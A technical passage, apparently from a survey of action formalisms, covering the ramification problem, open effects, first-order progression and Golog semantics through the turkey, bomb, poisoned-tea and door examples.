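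The designer could list the end of the walk as another effect of shooting, but would have to do the same for every other way of killing a turkey. The number of cases can also grow exponentially. In *Ramification and Causality*, Thielscher (1997) considers a main switch that feeds n circuits, each with its own switch and lamp. Listing all the effects of the main switch takes 2ⁿ⁺¹ action laws, or 2,048 for ten circuits.

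The constraint "whatever walks is alive" does not by itself determine the indirect effect, since it is equivalent to its contrapositive, "whatever is dead does not walk". Norman McCain and Hudson Turner argued in 1995 that causation lacks this symmetry, as *Tractable Epistemic Reasoning with Functional Fluents, Static Causal Laws and Postdiction* (2014) recounts. Killing a turkey stops it walking, but making it walk does not bring it back to life. Whoever writes the axioms must therefore specify the direction of causation as well as the constraint.

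### From the shot to the end of the walk

In Thielscher's solution, the designer states which fluents can influence which others. In the turkey example, Dead can influence Walking, but not the reverse. For each way of violating a constraint, a procedure generates the repairs that these influences permit. It produces one causal relationship for the turkey, which is that Dead(y) causes ¬Walking(y). The ten circuits need 40 causal relationships, four for each circuit.

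The fluent calculus applies causal relationships to an intermediate state, which contains only the direct effects of the action. It also keeps a record of the effects so far, where −F stands for F becoming false. With v and e for the current state and effects, and v′ and e′ for the next ones, Thielscher's definition for the turkey is:

(48) Causes(v, e, v′, e′) ↔ ∃y ∃w [e = Dead(y) ◦ w ∧ v′ ◦ Walking(y) = v ∧ e′ = e ◦ −Walking(y)]

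If something has just died and is still walking, the next state is the same without the walking. The update axiom for a fatal shot applies under the same condition as (37), a loaded gun and a live animal. With s′ for Do(Shoot(x, y), s), it becomes:

(49) State(s) ◦ Dead(y) = z ◦ Loaded(x) → Ramify(z, Dead(y) ◦ −Loaded(x), State(s′))

Here z is the intermediate state, and Ramify means that zero or more causal relationships, applied one after another, lead from z to the final state. Let r stand for everything else that is true in S0. The calculation runs as follows:

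| Step | State | Effects so far |
|---|---|---|
| Before the shot | Loaded(Gun) ◦ Walking(Turkey) ◦ r | none |
| Direct effects | Walking(Turkey) ◦ Dead(Turkey) ◦ r | −Loaded(Gun) ◦ Dead(Turkey) |
| Indirect effect | Dead(Turkey) ◦ r | −Loaded(Gun) ◦ Dead(Turkey) ◦ −Walking(Turkey) |

The direct effects alone would violate constraint (47), so the last row is the only possible result. If the turkey had been standing still, the direct effects would have satisfied the constraint, and no causal relationship would have applied.

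The record of effects matters because different actions can lead to the same intermediate state. Suppose a spring connects two switches so that they cannot both stay closed. Closing either one while the other is closed gives an intermediate state with both closed. The record shows which switch was just closed, so we can infer that the other one springs open.

Ramify has to cover chains of any finite length, which a first-order definition cannot do in general. Thielscher therefore uses a second-order one. Write p and q for pairs of a state and its effects. Then q is reachable from p if:

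(50) ∀R [∀u R(u, u) ∧ ∀u ∀v ∀w (R(u, v) ∧ Causes(v, w) → R(u, w)) → R(p, q)]

The formula holds if every relation R that links each pair to itself and extends across each single causal step also links p with q. Only pairs connected by a finite chain of causal steps meet this condition. The version in the 2000 report also requires the chain to continue until no causal relationship would change anything.

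The order in which indirect effects occur can affect the result. In one of Thielscher's circuits, closing a switch completes a lamp's circuit and also activates a relay that breaks that circuit. A detector stays on once it has registered light. If the relay acts first, the lamp never lights and the detector stays off. If the lamp flashes first, the detector may come on. Both outcomes satisfy all the constraints, so an action whose direct effect is certain can have an uncertain result. A rule that always selects the smallest change would exclude the outcome with the detector on, because that outcome changes one more fluent.

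### Compiling the constraint beforehand

Successor-state axioms can include indirect effects from the start. McIlraith (1997), in *A Closed-Form Solution to the Ramification Problem (Sometimes)*, developed a method for this using the example of a power plant. Water enters a header if the pump is on and both the pump and its power supply work. After someone turns the pump on, minimizing change allows three outcomes: water enters, the power supply fails, or the pump fails. Only the first is intended. McIlraith therefore treats an implication as defining the fluent on its right-hand side, so this constraint can affect whether water enters the header but not whether the pump works.

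For the turkey, the designer has to write the constraint as Dead(y, s) → ¬Walking(y, s), with Walking on the right. The compilation then treats the constraint like an effect axiom that refers to the situation after the action. Assuming that the list of direct and indirect causes is complete, it produces what McIlraith calls an intermediate successor-state axiom. If no action starts a turkey walking, this is:

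(51) Walking(y, Do(a, s)) ↔ Walking(y, s) ∧ ¬Dead(y, Do(a, s))

The right-hand side still mentions the new situation. Regression removes this by replacing Dead(y, Do(a, s)) with the right-hand side of its own axiom:

(52) Walking(y, Do(a, s)) ↔ Walking(y, s) ∧ ¬Dead(y, s) ∧ ¬∃x [a = Shoot(x, y) ∧ Loaded(x, s)]

A turkey is walking after an action if it was walking before, was not dead, and the action was not a shot at it with a loaded gun. This is an ordinary successor-state axiom and needs neither an intermediate state nor second-order closure.

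The method works only if the fluents fall into layers, with each constraint defining a fluent in terms of fluents from lower layers. For example, Dead belongs to a lower layer than Walking. McIlraith found this structure common in descriptions of industrial equipment without feedback loops, where it is also plausible to assume that the list of causes is complete.

The consistency condition on effect axioms must now also cover indirect effects. Suppose a hunter can entice a turkey to walk. If the turkey is dead, the effect axiom makes Walking true, but the constraint that only live turkeys walk makes it false, so the action needs the precondition that the turkey is alive. Thielscher's 1997 theory yields this restriction without a separate axiom. No causal relationship leads from "dead and walking" to a permitted state, so enticing a dead turkey has no successor state. The constraint that gives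 shooting an extra effect therefore also gives enticing a precondition.

### Paying at every update or once

With causal relationships, the agent computes indirect effects at every update. When someone operates the main switch of the ten circuits, the agent may have to apply up to ten relationships, even if it only needs to know about one lamp. With compiled axioms, it can regress a question about one lamp through that lamp's axiom alone. An agent that needs the whole new state has to work out all ten lamps with either method.

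Compilation makes the axioms longer. McIlraith's intermediate axiom for the water has six atoms, while the final one has 15 because it contains every action that can start, stop, break or repair the equipment the flow depends on. If each fluent depended on two fluents in the layer below, ten layers could produce more than a thousand copies of conditions from the bottom layer. When the final axioms become unwieldy, McIlraith recommends keeping the intermediate ones, which refer to lower fluents by name, much like the shared definitions for the lamp.

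The intermediate form also makes changes easier. If turkeys can also die from poisoned grain, the designer has to change the axiom for Dead and recompile (52), but (51) stays the same. In the fluent calculus, the new action needs its own update axiom, and the existing causal relationship accounts for the effect on walking.

*Ontology-based Representation and Reasoning on Process Models* objects that causal relationships require an additional formalism and extra assertions from the user. Generating the relationships automatically reduces this work, but the user still has to say which fluents influence which. McIlraith's method requires the same information, though the user provides it less visibly, by choosing which fluent to put on the right of an implication.

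*Alternating Abduction and Planning over Temporal Dynamic Knowledge Graphs* (2026) derives indirect effects from definitions instead of causal rules. A derived fact disappears when every set of facts that supports it has lost a member. If "walking" is defined as "alive and moving on foot", killing the turkey also stops it walking. But if Walking and Dead are both basic facts that exclude each other, adding Dead to a walking turkey makes the state inconsistent. The method reports this conflict but does not repair it, so the direction of causation has to come from the choice of definitions.

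Compilation also loses the flash of light in the relay circuit. The constraints there form layers, and the compiled axioms give the fluents' values after everything has settled. The relay is on, so the lamp is off, and the detector stays off. The detector might have caught the flash, but that possibility depends on an intermediate state that these axioms do not represent.

### Constraints that form a cycle

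Suppose a cable is plugged into an adapter, so that a robot carrying either one carries both. Carrying the cable depends on carrying the adapter and vice versa, so neither fluent can be in a lower layer than the other. If we still wrote intermediate axioms, each would make the robot carry one object whenever it carries the other. When the robot waits with empty hands, these axioms allow it to still carry nothing, but they also allow it to suddenly carry both, because carrying each object would account for carrying the other. The axioms therefore don't determine the next state, and regression would keep replacing each fluent with the other and never end.

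Causal relationships avoid this because a chain has to start with an effect of the action. Waiting has no effects, so nothing happens. In Thielscher's example, the adapter is also connected to an Ethernet card. Picking up the card causes the robot to carry the adapter, which causes it to carry the cable. The relationships also lead back from the cable to the adapter and the card, but the robot already carries those, so the chain ends.

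Some cycles never reach a stable state. In an electric bell, a closed contact switches on a magnet, which opens the contact. This switches off the magnet, and the contact closes again. A chain of causal relationships for the bell would run forever, so the axioms would provide no next state. Thielscher's informal guideline is that one update should cover what happens until an agent has a chance to intervene, so a model of the bell would have to divide the ringing into several updates. For cyclic constraints more generally, *A general first-order solution to the ramification problem with cycles* (Straß and Thielscher, 2013) replaced the second-order treatment with a first-order one.

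## The exploding bomb: effects that cannot be listed, and the limits of updating

When a shot stops a turkey walking, the action names the turkey. A bomb destroys whatever happens to be near it, and the action names only the bomb. Thielscher gives this effect axiom:

(53) Bomb(x) ∧ Nearby(x, y, s) → Destroyed(y, Do(Explodes(x), s))

Bomb has no situation argument because nothing becomes or stops being a bomb in this domain. After we fill in a particular bomb and situation, the variable y remains, so the explosion may destroy nothing, three objects or infinitely many. Thielscher calls this an open effect, meaning an effect on objects that are not among the action's arguments. His procedure for generating update axioms does not cover such effects.

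### One axiom for Destroyed

Reiter's construction needs no change. A successor-state axiom describes one fluent for an arbitrary object, so y is an argument of the fluent and the action does not have to supply it:

(54) Destroyed(y, Do(a, s)) ↔ Destroyed(y, s) ∨ ∃x [a = Explodes(x) ∧ Bomb(x) ∧ Nearby(x, y, s)]

Suppose that the action Take(y, x) moves y away from x, and that nothing else affects what is near what:

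(55) Nearby(x, y, Do(a, s)) ↔ Nearby(x, y, s) ∧ a ≠ Take(y, x)

Someone takes a vase away from bomb B, and then B explodes. Let S1 be the situation after the vase is moved and S2 the situation after the explosion. Regressing through the explosion gives:

Destroyed(Vase, S2) ↔ Destroyed(Vase, S1) ∨ [Bomb(B) ∧ Nearby(B, Vase, S1)]

By (55), the vase is not near the bomb in S1, and taking it away destroyed nothing. The right-hand side reduces to Destroyed(Vase, S0), so the vase is intact at the end if it was intact at the start.

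A question about many objects takes no more steps. "Is everything in the room destroyed in S2?" regresses to:

∀y [InRoom(y) → Destroyed(y, S0) ∨ (Bomb(B) ∧ Nearby(B, y, S0) ∧ y ≠ Vase)]

The calculation is the same whether the room has two objects or a million, although checking the answer against the initial facts may take longer with a million.

### An update that only describes what it adds

The update axiom for mixing contains the fluent that it adds, Poisoned(y). For the explosion, no such list exists when the designer writes the axiom. Thielscher therefore uses a variable for the added fluents and states a condition that determines its value. With w for this variable, the axiom is:

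(56) Bomb(x) ∧ ∀f [∃z (w = f ◦ z) ↔ ∃y (f = Destroyed(y) ∧ Holds(Nearby(x, y), s) ∧ ¬Holds(f, s))] → State(Do(Explodes(x), s)) = State(s) ◦ w

A fluent is part of w if and only if it has the form Destroyed(y), where y is near the bomb and not yet destroyed. The new state is the old one with w added.

The axiom in Thielscher's paper differs only in having "for all y" in front of the whole equivalence instead of "there is a y" on one side. If the vase was near the bomb, Destroyed(Vase) would then have to be in w when y is the vase and absent from w when y is the chair. No w could do both, so the axiom would leave the next state open. The 1999 calculus also needs the condition that w contains no fluent twice, which holds automatically when states are sets.

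Thielscher concedes that such an axiom no longer solves the inferential frame problem at the point where the action takes place, although it still solves the representational one. Applying (56) once gives State(s) ◦ w, but w is only a name for whatever meets the condition. To prove whether the radio is destroyed, we have to substitute Destroyed(Radio) for f and check whether the radio was near the bomb. The chair and every other object need their own substitutions. Axiom (54) also requires a separate substitution and check for each object.

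The concession applies mainly to facts that were false before the explosion. If the aunt was alive and the axiom removes nothing, Alive(Aunt) is still part of State(s) ◦ w, whatever w contains. But to show that the tea is still harmless, we must check that Poisoned(Tea) is not in w. If the bomb also killed everyone near it, the axiom would have to remove an unlisted collection of Alive fluents, and showing that any particular person survived would require a check too.

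An agent that knows exactly which objects are near the bomb can go through them and write out w, which makes the update explicit again. If each of ten objects may or may not be near the bomb, and none is destroyed yet, w has 1,024 possible values.

### Adding the effects and forgetting the old values

A similar difficulty arises in the situation calculus when an agent updates its description instead of regressing questions. Lin and Reiter gave the general definition of such an update, called a progression, in 1997. *On First-Order Definability and Computability of Progression for Local-Effect Actions and Beyond* (Liu and Lakemeyer, 2009) states it in terms of interpretations. A set of sentences about the new situation is a progression if the interpretations that make it true are exactly those that agree with some interpretation of the original theory on the values of all fluents in the new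 situation and on everything that does not depend on situations.

Lin and Reiter also showed how to obtain a progression. They start with the old description and add the successor-state axioms for the action that took place, which relate the new value of each fluent to the old values. They then forget the old values.

Forgetting a fact means weakening a description so that it contains no information about that fact but still implies everything else it did before. To forget a single atom, we write the description once with the atom replaced by "true" and once with it replaced by "false", and join the two with "or".

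This avoids the loss of information in the STRIPS example, where the robot closed the door. Given "the door is open" and "the door is closed or the window is open", we first replace "the door is open" with "true", which leaves "the window is open". Replacing it with "false" gives a contradiction, so that case drops out. We then add the effect of the action and correctly conclude that the door is closed and the window is open. Lin and Reiter interpret STRIPS as a mechanism for computing progression, which gives a standard for what its deletions should preserve.

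An atom can also be implicit in a general statement. In an example from Liu and Lakemeyer, the description is "every block is clear". After the agent forgets whether blocks A and B are clear, the description becomes "every block other than A and B is clear".

### Where first-order logic runs out

The bomb can change Destroyed for any number of objects, so forgetting a few atoms is not enough. We have to forget the entire old predicate. Let S1 now be the situation after B explodes in S0. If B is a bomb, the progression is:

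(57) ∃R [K(R) ∧ ∀y (Destroyed(y, S1) ↔ R(y) ∨ Nearby(B, y, S1))]

K(R) stands for the initial facts, with R in place of the old predicate Destroyed and S1 in place of S0 everywhere else. Replacing S0 with S1 is safe because the explosion changes no other fluent. The formula means that some collection R fits everything the agent knew about the destroyed objects, and that the objects now destroyed are those in R and those near the bomb.

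R ranges over collections of objects, so (57) is a second-order formula. Sometimes we can find an equivalent formula without R, but not always. Suppose that certain pairs of objects are connected, that these connections never change, and that exactly one object of each connected pair was destroyed before the explosion:

(58) Connected(x, y) → [Destroyed(x, S0) ↔ ¬Destroyed(y, S0)]

Suppose also that every object is near the bomb. After the explosion everything is destroyed, so nobody can tell which objects were destroyed before. However, the initial facts still imply something about the connections:

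(59) ∃R ∀x ∀y [Connected(x, y) → (R(x) ↔ ¬R(y))]

The objects must be divisible into two groups so that every connection runs from one group to the other. A ring of three, five or any other odd number of objects makes this impossible. A first-order formula can rule out rings of one particular length, but no single formula can rule out all odd rings. That takes an infinite list of formulas, one for each odd length.

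In other cases even an infinite list is too weak. Lin and Reiter conjectured that a simpler definition of progression, which keeps only the first-order consequences about the new situation, could lose information. Vassos and Levesque (2008) proved the conjecture in *On the Progression of Situation Calculus Basic Action Theories* by constructing a case where this happens. They also proved that the simpler definition gives correct answers for a large class of questions, including some that quantify over situations. They prefer it for those questions because it always stays within first-order logic. The result also appears in their journal article, *How to progress a database III* (2013).

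The fluent calculus can express (59) without a second-order quantifier, because its states are objects. A variable for the old state can do the work of R:

(60) ∃z ∀x ∀y [Connected(x, y) → (Holds(Destroyed(x), z) ↔ ¬Holds(Destroyed(y), z))]

This means the same as (59) only if there is a state for every possible collection of destroyed objects, which the second-order axiom in *FLUX* guarantees. Reification therefore moves the second-order part from the description of each new situation to the general axioms about states. Reasoning from the description is still as hard with the unknown z as it is with R.

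### Local effects and the tea

An action has local effects if it can change fluents only for objects among its own arguments. The atoms it can change form its characteristic set, which is always finite. Progression only has to forget the old values of these atoms, and every other fact keeps its value. Liu and Lakemeyer used this to prove that progression through a local-effect action always has a first-order form that a program can compute. Earlier work had shown that such a form exists but not how to find it.

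Mixing belongs to this class because Mix(Nephew, Milk, Tea) can change only Poisoned(Tea), and the tea is an argument of the action. Drinking also belongs, because only the drinker can die.

To progress the mixing by hand, start with the witness's evidence that the tea was harmless and both people were alive. We also need to know that the tea and the milk are different, and that the aunt and the nephew are different people. The successor-state axiom for the one affected atom is:

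(61) Poisoned(Tea, S1) ↔ Poisoned(Tea, S0) ∨ Poisoned(Milk, S0)

Here S1 is the situation after the mixing. We now forget Poisoned(Tea, S0). Replacing it with "true" contradicts the witness, so only the "false" case remains, and (61) becomes Poisoned(Tea, S1) ↔ Poisoned(Milk, S0). Since the mixing changes nothing else, we can write S1 for S0 in all the remaining facts:

(62) Alive(Nephew, S1) ∧ Alive(Aunt, S1) ∧ [Poisoned(Tea, S1) ↔ Poisoned(Milk, S1)]

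The description still does not settle whether the milk is poisoned, but it records that the tea and the milk are now either both poisoned or both harmless.

When the aunt drinks the tea, the only affected atom is Alive(Aunt). The same procedure gives:

Alive(Nephew, S2) ∧ [Alive(Aunt, S2) ↔ ¬Poisoned(Tea, S2)] ∧ [Poisoned(Tea, S2) ↔ Poisoned(Milk, S2)]

The aunt is dead, so the tea is poisoned, and therefore the milk is too. This conclusion is about the milk in S2, whereas regression gave an answer about S0. *Query Evaluation and Progression in AOL Knowledge Bases* (Lakemeyer and Levesque, 1999) describes progression as forgetting the history of actions and treating the result as a new initial description. A detective who keeps only the updated description can no longer ask whether the tea was poisoned before the nephew touched it.

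In this calculation the witness removed one of the two cases. Suppose instead that nobody observed the tea, and the only evidence is that the tea or the sugar was poisoned. Forgetting the old state of the tea now leaves both cases:

Poisoned(Tea, S1) ∨ [Poisoned(Sugar, S1) ∧ (Poisoned(Tea, S1) ↔ Poisoned(Milk, S1))]

If the tea was already poisoned, it still is. If not, the sugar is poisoned, and the tea is poisoned if and only if the milk is. The formula simplifies to two facts: the tea or the sugar is poisoned, and if the milk is poisoned, so is the tea.

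### Global effects and the bomb

In Liu and Lakemeyer's second class, normal actions, an action can change a fluent for objects it does not name. The conditions for these changes may mention only fluents on which the action has at most local effects. In their example, moving a briefcase also moves everything inside it but does not change what is inside.

The explosion meets this requirement. It affects Destroyed for any number of objects, but the condition in (54) mentions only Bomb, which never changes, and Nearby, which the explosion does not affect.

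The class also restricts the initial description. Destroyed may occur only in statements that give a sufficient condition for being destroyed or a necessary one, and the condition itself may not mention Destroyed. Liu and Lakemeyer call such a description semi-definitional. For example:

InCellar(y) → Destroyed(y, S0)

Destroyed(y, S0) → Wooden(y)

Everything in the cellar is destroyed, and only wooden things are destroyed. Statement (58) does not have this form, because it makes whether one object is destroyed depend on whether another is destroyed. Whether the bomb belongs to the class therefore depends on both the action and what the agent knows at the start.

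With a semi-definitional description, we can eliminate R by a method that goes back to Wilhelm Ackermann (1935). If one condition implies that an object was destroyed, and that in turn implies a second condition, we connect the two conditions directly and drop the middle. Once we know that B is a bomb, the successor-state axiom for the explosion splits into three statements:

- If y is destroyed in S1 and was not near B, it was destroyed in S0.
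- If y was destroyed in S0, it is destroyed in S1.
- If y was near B, it is destroyed in S1.

Together with the initial facts, this gives two sufficient conditions for Destroyed(y, S0) and two necessary ones. Connecting each sufficient condition with each necessary one gives four statements. One is trivial, since it only repeats that a destroyed object is destroyed. The other three, and the statement about objects near the bomb, make up the new description:

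InCellar(y) → Wooden(y)

InCellar(y) → Destroyed(y, S1)

Destroyed(y, S1) ∧ ¬Nearby(B, y, S1) → Wooden(y)

Nearby(B, y, S1) → Destroyed(y, S1)

Destroyed objects that were near the bomb may now be made of anything, but any other destroyed objects must be wooden. The new description is again semi-definitional, so the agent can progress it through a second bomb's explosion in the same way.

Liu and Claßen (2024), in *First-Order Progression beyond Local-Effect and Normal Actions*, work through a similar explosion that breaks every unshielded object. At the start, no object except possibly A is broken. Afterwards, every unshielded object is broken, and no shielded object is broken except possibly A.

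### A box falls off a shelf

Some global effects depend on other global effects. In Liu and Claßen's main example, someone drops a box from a shelf. Everything in the box breaks, and the box and its contents are no longer on the shelf. The contents break only if the box was on the shelf before the drop. The action is not normal because this condition depends on what is on the shelf, which the drop also changes for objects that the action does not name.

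Liu and Claßen's acyclic actions allow such dependencies as long as they do not form a loop. In the example, whether an object breaks depends on whether it is on the shelf, but not the reverse. The procedure first forgets which objects were broken, which produces new statements about what was on the shelf. It rewrites these in semi-definitional form, then forgets the old contents of the shelf.

At the start, the box contains a vase and stands on the shelf, and no broken object is inside anything. After the fall, neither the box nor its contents are on the shelf, and everything in the box is broken. Every broken object is either in the box or not inside anything.

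The rewriting works only if the conditions for each effect mention other globally affected fluents in a simple enough way. The initial description must also treat each globally affected fluent separately, so it cannot contain a statement such as "everything broken is on the shelf", which connects two of them. Liu and Claßen describe their class as strictly larger than the normal actions. Claßen and Liu later qualified this claim, because normal actions allow such statements in the initial description.

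The class still excludes loops. Liu and Claßen give the example of a counter, whose new value depends on its old value. The same problem arises if fire spreads from each burning object to its neighbours, because which objects burn next depends on which are burning now.

### How long the new description becomes

A first-order progression is of little use if it is too long to search. Claßen and Liu's 2026 paper gives upper bounds for all three classes. They measure size by counting atoms, quantifiers and the connectives "and", "or" and "not". In their bounds, n is the size of the initial description and m the size of the successor-state axioms. The number of atoms in the characteristic set is c, and d is the length of the longest chain of dependencies between fluents. Up to a constant factor, the size after one action is at most:

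| Kind of action | Size of the new description |
|---|---|
| Local-effect | 2ᶜ · (n + m) |
| Normal | 2ᶜ · (n + m)² |
| Acyclic | 2ᶜ⁺ᵈ · (n + m) |

The factor 2ᶜ comes from forgetting c atoms, each of which may have been true or false. If the actions and fluents are fixed, c cannot grow with the number of objects in the world. It is at most l · bᵃ, where l is the number of fluents with local effects, b the number of arguments of the action, and a the largest number of arguments of any fluent. For mixing, this bound is 2 · 3¹ = 6, but c is actually 1.

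The agent's knowledge can rule out many of the cases. Liu and Lakemeyer describe an action that moves block A from block B to block C. It can affect five atoms: whether B is clear, whether C is clear, whether A is on B, whether A is on C, and whether A's height is an even number of blocks. Five atoms would give 32 cases, but the agent knows all of their initial values except whether the height is even, so only two cases remain.

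The square in the bound for normal actions comes from pairing every sufficient condition with every necessary one. The acyclic bound has no square, even though acyclic actions allow more complicated effects, because the initial description is stricter. If no statement in it connects two globally affected fluents, we can combine all the sufficient conditions for a fluent with "or" and all the necessary ones with "and", and a single implication then replaces all the pairs. Claßen and Liu show that normal actions with the same restriction also have the bound 2ᶜ · (n + m).

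In the bomb example, Destroyed is the only fluent that the explosion affects globally, so no statement can connect two such fluents. The explosion has no local effects, so c is 0. The new description therefore grows at most linearly with n + m, however many objects the bomb destroys. This holds even though the effect is open, which prevents the designer from listing the changes.

### What repeated updates do to the size

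All three bounds are for a single action. For a sequence of k local-effect actions, Liu and Lakemeyer give a size of about 2ᵏᶜ · n, where c is now the size of the largest characteristic set. If each action affects one atom whose old value is unknown, the bound doubles with each action and grows by a factor of 1,048,576 after 20 actions. With five such atoms per action, it grows by the same factor after four actions.

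Growth that is linear for each action can thus be exponential over a history, just as regression can produce exponentially long formulas. The bound for normal actions would grow even faster if an agent could apply it repeatedly. Ignoring m and constant factors, it would square the description's size with each action, so a size of 100 would become 10,000 after one action, 100 million after two and 10¹⁶ after three.

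These are worst cases, and simplifying after each action can prevent the growth. For example, suppose the lamp whose regressed formula roughly doubled with each toggle is initially off, and nobody knows whether it is connected. After one toggle, progression gives "the lamp is on if and only if it is connected". After two, it gives "the lamp is off" again, and the description keeps alternating between these two statements.

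Liu and Lakemeyer also identify a kind of description that avoids copying the whole description for each case. It consists of clauses with universal variables, such as "if x is not the vase, then x is not near the bomb or x is destroyed". The conditions at the front may use only equality, and the successor-state axioms for a particular action must not need quantifiers. To forget an atom, the procedure combines each clause that contains the atom with each clause that contains its negation, then deletes the originals and leaves all other clauses unchanged. If few clauses mention the atom, and each mentions it only a few times, forgetting it takes time proportional to the size of the description. For the tea and the sugar, this method produces the two short facts directly.

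A further problem with normal and acyclic actions is that the new description may not have the form that the next update requires. Liu and Claßen (2025), in *On Action Theories with Iterable First-Order Progression*, illustrate this with a shield and an explosion. Initially, no shielded object is broken. Someone then shields object A, which may already have been shielded. The procedure produces a disjunction in which either every shielded object, including A, is intact, or every shielded object other than A is intact. This disjunction is not in semi-definitional form, so the method for normal actions does not apply to the explosion that follows.

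The problem in this example is only notational. The first alternative implies the second, so their disjunction is equivalent to the second, that every shielded object other than A is intact. This statement has the right form.

Other cases do not simplify. Suppose the agent knows that if the vase is near the bomb, every red box is destroyed, and if it is not, every blue box is destroyed. There are boxes of both colours, and nobody knows where the vase is. Each statement gives a sufficient condition for a box to be destroyed, so the description is semi-definitional. Someone then moves the vase away from the bomb. The agent has to forget where the vase was, which leaves "all the red boxes are destroyed or all the blue boxes are destroyed".

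No semi-definitional description is equivalent to this one, under which the destroyed objects could be exactly the red boxes or exactly the blue boxes. A semi-definitional description sets a lower and an upper limit on the set of destroyed objects, so if it allows two sets, it also allows their intersection. The red boxes and the blue boxes have no members in common, so a semi-definitional description that allowed both sets would also allow nothing to be destroyed, which the original description rules out.

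Liu and Claßen solve this with what they call disjunctive normal theories, which allow "or" between semi-definitional statements, and they update each alternative separately. A fluent now counts as local only if every action in the domain affects it locally. The bomb domain qualifies, because (55) changes Nearby only for the two objects that Take names. Its progression therefore remains first-order through any sequence of takings and explosions.

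A larger class, PANACK (short for "Pan-Ackermann"), also covers the falling box. It lets a global effect depend on another globally affected fluent if that fluent determines only whether the effect occurs, not which objects it affects. In the example, the fluent is whether the box is on the shelf, and the action names both objects. PANACK also permits circular dependencies. The theorems for both classes guarantee that a first-order description exists after every sequence of actions, but they do not limit its size.

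### Keeping the questions decidable

Querying a first-order description can be undecidable even when the description is short. Claßen and Liu therefore consider two restricted languages in which a program can always determine whether a description implies an answer. One allows at most two variables, which a formula may reuse. The other, universal theories with constants, allows any number of variables, but its statements must begin with "for all", contain no "there is", and use no functions other than names.

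For local-effect, normal and acyclic actions, Claßen and Liu prove that progressing a theory in either language gives a description in the same language. This is not obvious for two variables, because forgetting a predicate can produce a first-order statement that requires more than two. For universal theories, Marcelo Arenas and colleagues had already shown that the progression always stays in the language but may be infinite, and that no program can decide in every case whether a finite one exists. Claßen and Liu prove that a finite one always exists for these three classes of action.

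The example of the connected objects shows why the restriction on actions and initial facts matters. Statement (58) belongs to both languages because it uses two variables and begins with "for all", but its progression through the explosion needs infinitely many formulas, one for each odd length of ring.

In both languages, the problem of what a description implies is decidable but coNEXPTIME-complete, so no method can always solve it in polynomial time. The length of the description also matters, because every satisfiable two-variable sentence has a model whose number of objects is at most exponential in the sentence's length. If an update doubles that length, it squares the limit on how large a model a program may have to consider.

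Claßen and Liu acknowledge that implementations and benchmarks for theories of this generality are still lacking.

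## The door: one agent program run on histories and on states

Working agent programs use much simpler theories than these. Golog, a programming language for agents, is based on the situation calculus, and FLUX is based on the fluent calculus. *Reconciling Situation Calculus and Fluent Calculus* (Schiffel and Thielscher, 2006), whose example is a single door, translates domains between the two calculi and shows that a Golog program gives the same results on histories as on states.

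### From two axioms back to one

The door has one fluent, Closed, and two actions, Open and Close. The situation calculus needs one axiom:

(63) Closed(Do(a, s)) ↔ a = Close ∨ [Closed(s) ∧ a ≠ Open]

The fluent calculus needs one for each action. Poss(a, s) means that action a is possible in s, and states are sets:

(64) Poss(Open, s) → State(Do(Open, s)) = State(s) − Closed

(65) Poss(Close, s) → State(Do(Close, s)) = State(s) ◦ Closed

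Thielscher's procedure for the Yale shooting scenario turned effect axioms into update axioms. Schiffel and Thielscher reverse it. For each action and fluent, they collect the conditions under which the update adds the fluent and those under which it removes it. Opening always removes Closed and closing always adds it, which gives two effect axioms:

¬Closed(Do(Open, s))

Closed(Do(Close, s))

The next step replaces the particular action with a variable:

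a = Open → ¬Closed(Do(a, s))

a = Close → Closed(Do(a, s))

So γ+ for Closed is a = Close, and γ− is a = Open. Putting these into Reiter's general form (9) gives exactly (63).

When several update axioms for an action add the same fluent, the translation joins their conditions with "or", which can produce very long axioms. The master switch with ten separately connected lamps had 1,024 update axioms, one for each combination of connections. Lamp 3 comes on in 512 of them, so the successor-state axiom for On₃ gets 512 alternatives with ten conditions each. Together these are equivalent to the single condition that lamp 3 is connected, but a program has to simplify the formula to reduce it to that condition.

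Like Thielscher's procedure, the translation covers only deterministic actions without open effects. A fluent with a value, such as a robot's position, must first become a true-or-false fluent with the value as an extra argument.

### Why the situation must be executable

A situation is executable if every action in its history was possible at the time. Schiffel and Thielscher prove that a statement about an executable situation follows from the axioms of one calculus if and only if its translation follows from the translated axioms of the other.

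To see why the theorem needs this restriction, suppose that opening is possible only when the door is closed, and that the door is already open in S0. Axiom (63) still implies ¬Closed(Do(Open, S0)). Axiom (64) implies nothing about the next state, because its condition is false, so that state could be any state, including one that contains Closed. Reiter's 1991 axioms, which apply only to possible actions, would also not determine whether the door is closed.

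The restriction causes no problems in Golog because an interpreter checks that an action is possible before adding it to the history. If the run starts in S0, every situation it reaches is executable.

### Programs made of actions and tests

Golog stands for "alGOl in LOGic", as De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues explain in *IndiGolog*, which describes a later version of the language. A planner searches for any sequence of actions that reaches a goal, whereas a Golog interpreter searches only for a way to carry out a program that leaves some choices open. The programmer therefore controls how much the interpreter has to search. One automated banking agent had a 40-page Golog program, and De Giacomo and colleagues consider the agent's task completely infeasible as a planning problem. Golog programs can also specify how an agent should behave, as in *Reactive Synthesis for Golog Specifications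 in the Propositional Situation Calculus* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues, 2026).

The basic constructs, with δ for a program and φ for a condition on fluents, are:

- a: perform the action a.
- φ?: continue only if φ is true.
- δ₁; δ₂: run δ₁ and then δ₂.
- δ₁ | δ₂: run either program.
- πx. δ: choose a value for x and run δ with it.
- δ*: run δ any number of times, including zero.
- Σδ: find a complete run of δ before performing any of its actions.

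The loop "while φ do δ" abbreviates (φ?; δ)*; ¬φ?, which repeats δ as long as φ is true and cannot finish until φ is false.

The search operator Σ matters when a choice can make the rest of the program fail. In the program (Open | Close); ¬Closed?, an agent that acts immediately may choose Close and then fail the test. With Σ in front of the whole program, the agent finds this out before acting and chooses Open. The original Golog searches the entire program before acting. IndiGolog searches only where the programmer writes Σ, so an agent can start a long program without first working out how it ends.

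Two predicates define what it means to run a program. Trans(δ, s, δ′, s′) means that one step of δ leads from s to s′ and leaves δ′ still to run. Final(δ, s) means that δ may stop in s. A complete run is a finite chain of Trans steps that ends where Final holds. With nil for the empty program, the rules for actions and tests are:

(66) Trans(a, s, δ′, s′) ↔ Poss(a, s) ∧ δ′ = nil ∧ s′ = Do(a, s)

(67) Trans(φ?, s, δ′, s′) ↔ φ[s] ∧ δ′ = nil ∧ s′ = s

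Here φ[s] means that φ is true in s. An action makes the history one step longer, and a test leaves it unchanged. Every other construct reduces to these two. For example, δ₁ | δ₂ can take any step that δ₁ or δ₂ can take.

### The same loop twice

With only Open and Close, every action settles whether the door is closed, so regressing that question takes one step however long the history is. To show the effect of a longer history, we can add visitors who are waiting outside and an action Admit(x), which lets in visitor x:

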